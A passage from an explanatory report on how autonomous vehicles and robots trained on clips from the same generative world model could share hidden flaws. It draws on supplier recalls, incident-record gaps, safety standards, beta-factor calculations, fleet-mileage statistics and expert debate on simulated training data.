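of them. Simple arithmetic already requires at least 72%, and the most they could share is 84%. Two systems that fail this often have little room to be anything but alike. To compare them properly, a tester would need easier conditions, in which each car usually stops, and a record of the runs in which neither did.

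All three cars predate NVIDIA's release of Cosmos, so Cosmos clips cannot explain the result. Similar sensors, training images or tests could have given the manufacturers the same weakness. Since companies can evidently develop a common weakness without sharing a generator, it would not prove that Cosmos was responsible if brands that used it all failed a similar test.

A fairer comparison would group cars by perception software supplier. Mobileye, for example, sells camera-based driver-assistance technology to many carmakers, so several brands may interpret a scene with closely related software. If brands with the same supplier failed on the same dummy while others stopped, the supplier would be the likely cause. No published road test appears to make that comparison. The Institute tested finished cars, and its results do not establish whether the Honda and the Mazda shared any relevant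 parts.

### One supplier's defect in many manufacturers' vehicles

There is much better evidence of faults spreading between companies through physical parts. In 2025 five manufacturers of trucks, buses and battery systems recalled products because of loose hardware inside battery packs. They named the same supplier, BorgWarner, and Akasol, a company it had bought. NHTSA's summary gives the size of each recall as first filed and after later expansions.

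| Company | First filing in 2025 | Number at first | Number after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Trucks | 5 February | 13 vehicles | 174 vehicles |
| Cummins | 11 March | 19 battery packs | 107 battery packs |
| Nova Bus | 25 March | 4 vehicles | 24 vehicles |
| Mack | 25 March | 7 vehicles | 17 vehicles |
| Gillig | 1 April | 15 vehicles | 27 vehicles |

On 29 May, almost four months after Volvo Trucks did, BorgWarner filed its own recall, which eventually covered 543 packs. The manufacturers kept expanding their recalls, often because a pack outside the original range had failed. In October 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the manufacturers had decided which vehicles to include and whether the repairs worked.

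Of these five companies, Volvo Trucks, Mack and Nova Bus belong to the Volvo Group, but the defect, which came from one source, also reached Cummins and Gillig, which do not. The companies took months to establish how far the problem extended, even with a named supplier and a part that mechanics could open and inspect.

The largest case of this kind involved the Japanese airbag maker Takata. Its inflators, which fill airbags with gas, used ammonium nitrate as a propellant. Years of heat and humidity could degrade the propellant so that it burned too fast, burst the metal housing and threw fragments at the people in the car. By NHTSA's count, the US recalls covered about 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 carmakers.

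A Takata inflator ruptured in a Honda in 2004, and Honda made its first recall, of about 4,000 cars, in November 2008. The national recall came in May 2015, about 11 years after the rupture, when Takata agreed to declare nearly 34 million inflators defective. The regulator added tens of millions more the following year. The delay was partly because the propellant aged slowly, so inflators could pass tests when new and fail a decade later.

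Like a defective inflator, a flawed generator could cause the same fault in products from different companies. But a carmaker installs an inflator unchanged, while a developer mixes generated clips with other data and trains a model on the result, so real footage may correct the flaw at one company and not at another. Takata's case is therefore closer to companies that build robots on the same downloaded weights, such as GR00T 2's, than to companies that each add some Cosmos clips to a large archive.

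A flaw in a generator would also be harder to trace than a faulty Takata inflator. Carmakers knew which inflators they had installed, and ruptured ones left fragments to examine, but a trained detector contains no identifiable piece of the clips it learned from. Once a company finds the flaw, though, it can send corrected software to its whole fleet within weeks, while owners of cars with Takata inflators had to take them to a workshop.

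### What incident records leave out

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a road incident to generated training data. This is only weak evidence that generated data has never caused one, because public records rarely contain the information needed to make the connection.

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in the filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, and entered "not reported" for gates and chains. It did the same in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), on collisions with poles. Explanations elsewhere in the forms identify the faulty component only by driving-system generation or software release and, for the poles, also by map version. A reader can therefore tell which program a car was running but not which recordings or clips were used to train it.

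The accounts of what went wrong are often too general to show whether a car failed to detect something or responded to it wrongly. Waymo attributed the collisions with gates to how its system had detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Only a detection failure would point towards the images used to train a detector. The school-bus filing is more specific. It describes a change in how the cars predict other road users' behaviour, but not whether engineers made that change with new code, a different network or new training data. Waymo has described its own generator, but none of these filings shows whether clips from it were used to train the recalled software.

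Reports on single crashes contain even less. NHTSA opened *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) after a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026. The file's opening summary contains only the kind of event, one injury, the generation of the driving system and an estimate of how many cars use it. Investigators can ask for more. NHTSA wrote to Waymo about the school buses in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents. That is a sensible way to find every car with one company's fault, but it does not lead to a second company whose software learned from the same clips.

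California also publishes annual reports of test drives in which a safety driver took control from the automated system. According to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the reports cover mileage, circumstances, location and conditions, and are not designed for comparison. They might show that safety drivers at two companies had to take control on wet nights, but not whether the two systems had missed the same kind of cyclist, or why.

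Suppose vehicles from the two companies in the opening example each hit a cyclist in a rain cape, a month apart and in different cities. The regulator would have two files with different company names and software versions, and little reason to connect them. To link the crashes to a generator, investigators would need each company's training records, including which model version had made which clips. They would then have to retrain both detectors without those clips and test them on real footage of caped cyclists, because detectors trained without any generated images might also have missed the cyclists.

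## What safety standards, regulators and safety experts say about shared causes

Before putting driverless cars on the road, a company has to argue that they are safe enough. It usually does this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a car has a camera-based detector and a separate monitor that can also apply the brakes, the safety case is likely to rely on the two failing independently. Training both on clips from the same generator can make that assumption false, even when the car's wiring and code show no fault.

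### How a safety case claims independence

Independent failures can greatly reduce the testing a company needs, as the calculation by Gottschalk and colleagues showed. Instead of directly testing whether a car misses at most one cyclist in 100 million, the company can make three easier claims in its safety case: the detector misses at most one in 10,000, the monitor misses at most one in 10,000, and the misses are independent. The evidence for the third claim is usually the design, such as having different suppliers write the two programs and running them on separate processors.

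ISO 26262, the main standard for the electronics of road vehicles, ranks safety requirements from A to D, with D the most stringent. A developer can meet a level D requirement with two elements that each satisfy level B. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that the elements must be "sufficiently independent"; otherwise, both must meet level D. Independence therefore saves development work as well as testing, which gives a company a motive to claim it.

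Engineers mean different things by "independence". Kirchner et al. (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose a neural network with a separate encoder for each kind of sensor, and liken this separation to the freedom from common cause failures that ISO 26262 requires of redundant subsystems. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a car in which a safety layer guards against the errors of a machine-learning layer, and its formal guarantees rest on an independence condition. It treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, although both use the same sensor readings. Both papers consider how information flows inside the car, which would not show a mistake that two networks had learned from the same training clips.

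Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* defines independence more strictly. Two elements are independent only if neither can make the other fail and their failures have no common root cause. Under this definition, a detector and a monitor that both learned from the same generator to ignore cyclists in rain capes are not independent, even if they run on separate hardware.

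### The beta factor

Railway signalling and the fire protection of nuclear plants both depend on redundancy, and Govardhan Rao (2026) describes common cause failures as a significant threat to such systems. The simplest way to allow for them is the beta factor, written $\beta$, which is the share of one channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. If each channel fails with probability $p$, a shared cause accounts for $\beta p$ of that and the channel's own faults for $(1-\beta)p$. Both channels fail if the shared cause occurs or if each has a fault of its own:

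$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p = 10^{-4}$, one failure in 10,000, the result depends almost entirely on $\beta$:

| Beta factor | Both channels fail once in |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 million encounters |
| 0.0001 | 50 million |
| 0.01 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 100,000 |

If each channel fails with probability $p = 1/10{,}000$, a beta factor of 0.1 makes joint failure a thousand times as likely as it would be if the channels were independent. To keep the shared part no larger than the independent part, $\beta$ has to be about as small as $p$, so that only one in 10,000 of a channel's failures has a shared cause. Making both channels ten times more reliable would make joint failure a hundred times less likely if they were independent, but only ten times less likely with $\beta = 0.1$.

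Under IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, engineers answer a series of questions about a design and convert the score into a beta factor, the estimated fraction of failures that share a cause. This method suits hardware because engineers have long experience with failures caused by shared cables and heat, but they have no comparable experience with shared generators.

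### Two suppliers and one generator

Suppose a carmaker buys its camera model from one supplier and its safety monitor from another, and both suppliers filled gaps in their rainy footage with clips from the same generator, which always draws cyclists in rain capes as shapeless figures. One cyclist in 100,000 wears a rain cape, and both systems miss all of them. The flaw then accounts for $10^{-5}$ of each system's $10^{-4}$ failure rate, or a tenth, so $\beta = 0.1$. The car misses about one cyclist in 100,000, compared with the one in 100 million claimed in the safety case.

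Neither supplier is likely to notice, because nine tenths of its failures have nothing to do with capes. Correcting one of the two systems would be enough. If the monitor's supplier uses real footage to train its system to recognise caped cyclists as reliably as others, the joint failure rate returns to about one in 100 million. Partial corrections help less, because if both systems find half of the caped cyclists and their remaining misses are independent, they still fail together 2.5 times in a million, about 250 times the rate assumed in the safety case.

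*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that estimating the distribution of one quantity requires data only on that quantity, while estimating the dependence between quantities requires joint data. If two suppliers each test on their own images, the results give a failure rate for each supplier but no information about $\beta$.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) conclude that a single channel based on machine learning cannot reach the safety level needed for the driverless freight trains they study. They propose adding a second channel and a voter, which takes the shorter distance when both channels report an obstacle and signals an error when they disagree for long. To make the channels independent, they recommend building one with conventional image processing and no AI, with two differently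 trained networks as an alternative. In both cases, they want a statistical test to verify independence.

Such a test would work in the example above. These two channels would fail together about ten times in a million representative encounters, while independent channels would almost certainly never do so. The test images have to be real, because both systems would recognise the generator's shapeless figures. The conventional channel is the safer choice for this problem because it does not learn from clips, although it may still struggle with the same dark, wet scenes.

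### What current standards and rules cover

ISO 26262 has a clause on dependent failures, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) gives a framework for identifying them in an annex. The definition of a common cause failure, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* repeats, refers to elements "of an item", meaning a system in one vehicle. The definition therefore doesn't cover detectors from two companies that miss the same kind of cyclist in different cities.

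Even within one vehicle, the standard fits this problem awkwardly. It covers hazards from malfunctions, not a system's nominal performance, and a detector that has learned exactly what its training clips contained is not obviously malfunctioning. Working checklists also have gaps. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, from an open-source project for vehicle software, omits training data and generators, though the project asks users to add missing causes. It does list reused modules, common libraries, the same development tools, the same staff, and even the same "social-cultural context" for teams with different staff. A shared source of training images surely belongs on the list too, if a shared culture can lead two teams to make the same mistake.

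ISO 21448 suits the cyclist case better because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) examines how developers can reduce testing under this standard by giving each redundant channel its own target. This is legitimate only if the channels share no failure modes, "such as identical functional deficiencies". Otherwise the developer has to include the dependence in the statistics. Two networks that learned the same error about cyclists seem a clear case of an identical deficiency. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* also extends dependent failure analysis to such deficiencies.

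The newest ISO text on the subject is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as covering AI elements within the vehicle. The development of AI outside the vehicle is out of scope, although developers may use the document as a reference where nothing more specific exists. It also has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, which would include a generator on a developer's servers. The generated clips fall under its chapter on datasets. Developers must look for gaps in their data that could cause harm, trace the root causes and choose countermeasures. A generator's repeated error is such a root cause, but the analysis concerns one developer's dataset. ISO's August 2024 draft covers redundant designs in an informative annex, which contains advice and no requirements.

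A worked example shows how a careful developer might still share a flaw with others. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the document to a traffic sign detector. The detector's 52,000 images from German roads include too few with heavy rain, so the developer adds synthetic ones, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. Someone then checks a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy, but this check is more likely to miss rare errors than common ones. If one image in 1,000 has a certain flaw, a reviewer who looks at 200 has an 18% chance of seeing an example.

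Hawkins also stresses that people who had no part in the development must create the verification data. These people may synthetically alter existing images when they can't obtain real ones. The example doesn't address whether they may use the same generator as the developers, so their data could still contain the same mistakes as the training data. The detector also starts from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, so the two vehicles have another source in common.

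UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, explicitly covers training data. The extract that GlobalSpec publishes includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including machine-learning training data, and of imprecise simulation models. A safety case for the car with two suppliers would have to consider whether the rainy clips were wrong. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessor, but the assessor need not come from outside the company, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, so the audit is unlikely to cover overlap with a competitor's data.

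On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run a safety management system, write a safety case, test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after launch. The rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, so an authority will mostly judge whether two channels are independent by reviewing the manufacturer's argument.

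The UN rules come closest to requiring disclosure in their provisions on simulation. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment proposed on 10 June, which GlobalAutoRegs also records, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain and describe how their system responds to failures, including through redundancy or diverse systems. Those documents would presumably cover a generator used for testing, but might omit one used only for training. An authority that compared files from ten manufacturers could notice the same generator in several. Draft guidance on interpreting the rules was due for refinement in September 2026 and could settle whether shared training data counts as a dependency.

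These UN rules do not apply to warehouse or factory robots. Makers of industrial robots often use ISO 13849-1, a machine-control standard that scores two-channel designs on their protection against common-cause failures. A design needs 65 of 100 points, and it can earn 15 for physical separation and 20 for using different technologies. A robot with a camera and a laser scanner could earn all 35 of those points even if the neural networks that process the two sensors' data were trained on the same generated warehouse.

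| Text | Treatment of training data shared by two channels | Disclosure of the generator, in published summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A common root cause by definition, but missing from a working checklist | Not mentioned |
| ISO 21448 | An identical deficiency, on one published reading | Not mentioned |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A possible flaw in each dataset | No specific guidelines for AI tools |
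| UL 4600 | Flawed training data is in scope; sharing is not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UN rules | Manufacturer describes redundancy and diversity (proposed) | Scope and limits of simulation tools (proposed) |
| ISO 13849-1 | No points for or against | Not mentioned |

A carmaker can act without a new rule, because ISO 26262 already expects carmakers and suppliers to agree in writing on who does which safety work and which documents they exchange. Stanford Law School recommends that agreements in physical AI cover testing access, technical documentation, notice of updates and cooperation after incidents. It also recommends that developers record the models, datasets and simulation versions behind their training evidence. With such records, the carmaker in the example could have found out that its two suppliers used the same generator.

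### What one fleet's mileage shows about another

Waymo responds to doubts about simulated training by citing its safety record. The company told Axios (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*) that over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers would have had, and a thirteenth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. The figures come from Waymo's own peer-reviewed research.

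If a certain kind of crash never happens in $M$ miles, its rate is below $3/M$ with 95% confidence, because a fleet with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Driving 127 million miles without such a crash would put the rate below one per 42 million miles. A developer who accepts 63% confidence could use $1/M$ and drive a third as far to claim the same limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that ISO 21448 permits this choice because it sets a minimum safety factor but no confidence level.

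The limit applies to that company's software on the roads it drove. It may not hold after a new release, as the school-bus recall showed, and by itself it is not evidence about a competitor's software. If two companies run the same supplier's software in similar cities, their miles can almost be added together. If they share only a generator, one company's miles are some evidence about the other's software, but weaker evidence than if both ran the same software.

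Suppose there is a 10% chance that a popular generator has a flaw that causes one crash every 10 million miles in any fleet that inherits it. Company A has driven 30 million miles without such a crash. If every company that trains on the generator inherits the flaw, A would have only a 5% chance of this record with a flawed generator, so the chance that the generator is flawed falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The same drop applies to company B, which uses the same generator and hasn't driven a mile. But if only half of the companies that train on a flawed generator inherit the flaw, A may simply have escaped it. The chance that the generator is flawed then falls only to 5.5%, and B's own chance of having the flaw falls from 5% to 2.8%. Company A's miles also have to include the relevant situation. Thirty million dry miles in Phoenix would provide almost no evidence about how the cars handle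 cyclists in rain capes.

Every company can miss a rarer flaw. Suppose ten companies each drive 10 million miles, and all ten have inherited a flaw that causes one crash per 100 million miles. Each company has a 90% chance of a clean record, and there is a 37% chance that all ten records are clean. Each company with a clean record can truthfully report that such crashes happen less than once in 3.3 million miles, but that limit is thirty times the flaw's actual crash rate, so it can't rule the flaw out. If one company does have a crash, it looks like an isolated event because the other nine have had none. Once each fleet has driven a billion miles, the expected total across all ten is 100 crashes.

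The remedy is to pool the records. A hundred million combined miles without a crash would lower the limit on the crash rate to one in 33 million miles, and two similar crashes at different companies would at least attract attention. The monitoring that the UN rules require could supply the data, but only if companies describe situations in the same terms and in enough detail. Ten reports of "collision with cyclist, night" would not show that the cyclists were wearing capes.

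### The dispute over simulated data

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios in February 2026 that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough and that companies don't test enough. She called using simulated data both to build and to validate world models "the ultimate in hubris" and predicted that it would cause deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argued that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every hazard. He said that nobody fully understands the risks of designing robotaxis on synthetic data, and asked where the "ground truth" is when "you have AI talking to AI".

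Developers reply that simulation is the only way to get some kinds of driving experience. Waymo says its world model can produce tornadoes and wandering elephants, which its cars would almost never meet in testing. Waabi compares how its system drives in the real world and in simulation, and reports a realism score of 99.7%. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, thinks companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators accept simulated driving tests, which is much of what Cummings asks for.

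Waabi's score is useful evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about the cases in dispute. A paired test compares a simulated drive with a real one, and nobody has a real drive for a case such as passing an elephant. If one cyclist in 100,000 wears a rain cape, the score would look the same whether the simulator depicted her well or badly. Waymo's record is stronger evidence because it is based on injuries on real roads. It shows that a company can combine simulation with a very large amount of real driving and have few serious crashes, but not how much simulation contributed or how a company with little real footage would fare.

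The critics' argument also has a weakness, because a developer without generated clips still has almost no examples of the rare situation, and its system may have the blind spot anyway. Experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that a few well-chosen clips can reduce errors around pedestrians and cyclists. The critics' best reply is that a company knows when it has no footage of a situation, but may think it has covered that situation if it trains on inaccurate clips. This is a reason to keep some real examples for testing, even a handful, but developers can do that and still use generators.

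Cummings and Koopman were discussing single developers. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, deals more directly with common causes. Zhang and colleagues write that every system trained inside a flawed world model, and every certification that relies on it, inherits the flaw "silently, at scale". In their example, a world model understates the risk of skidding in rain, so a car trained in it learns to drive too fast and then scores well when tested in the same model. They consider no existing benchmark adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use, and want the US standards institute NIST to develop shared evaluation methods. Until those exist, they would keep rigorous field testing compulsory. They also want independent parties to set the test conditions as well as run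 the tests.

The brief adds that an agency buying a driverless shuttle often has to rely on the vendor's own simulator, because only the vendor knows the sensors and past failures well enough to build a good one. It discloses that the institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and that one author, Fei-Fei Li, runs World Labs, which sells world models. Those interests would more naturally lead to reassurance, so the warning is somewhat more credible. However, the brief supports it only by argument and reports no measurement of how often flaws pass to several products.

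The same brief also favours a common world-model layer that small firms and public bodies could build on, with public money to sustain open models as "common reference points". This would reduce dependence on a few vendors, but more products would share the same model's mistakes. Reducing that dependence is compatible with limiting shared mistakes if the public money also pays for test footage that no generator has produced or altered.

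*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes homogeneity and correlated failures among the dangers of networks of AI agents, because many agents may run on a few similar models and share their weaknesses. The paper is about agents that interact, so its argument applies best where one vehicle has to compensate for another's mistake, as on the snow-covered road, and less well to two fleets that never meet. Defenders of sharing, such as Hedden and Raghavan, can fairly reply that a common model may be better than the separate ones it replaces.
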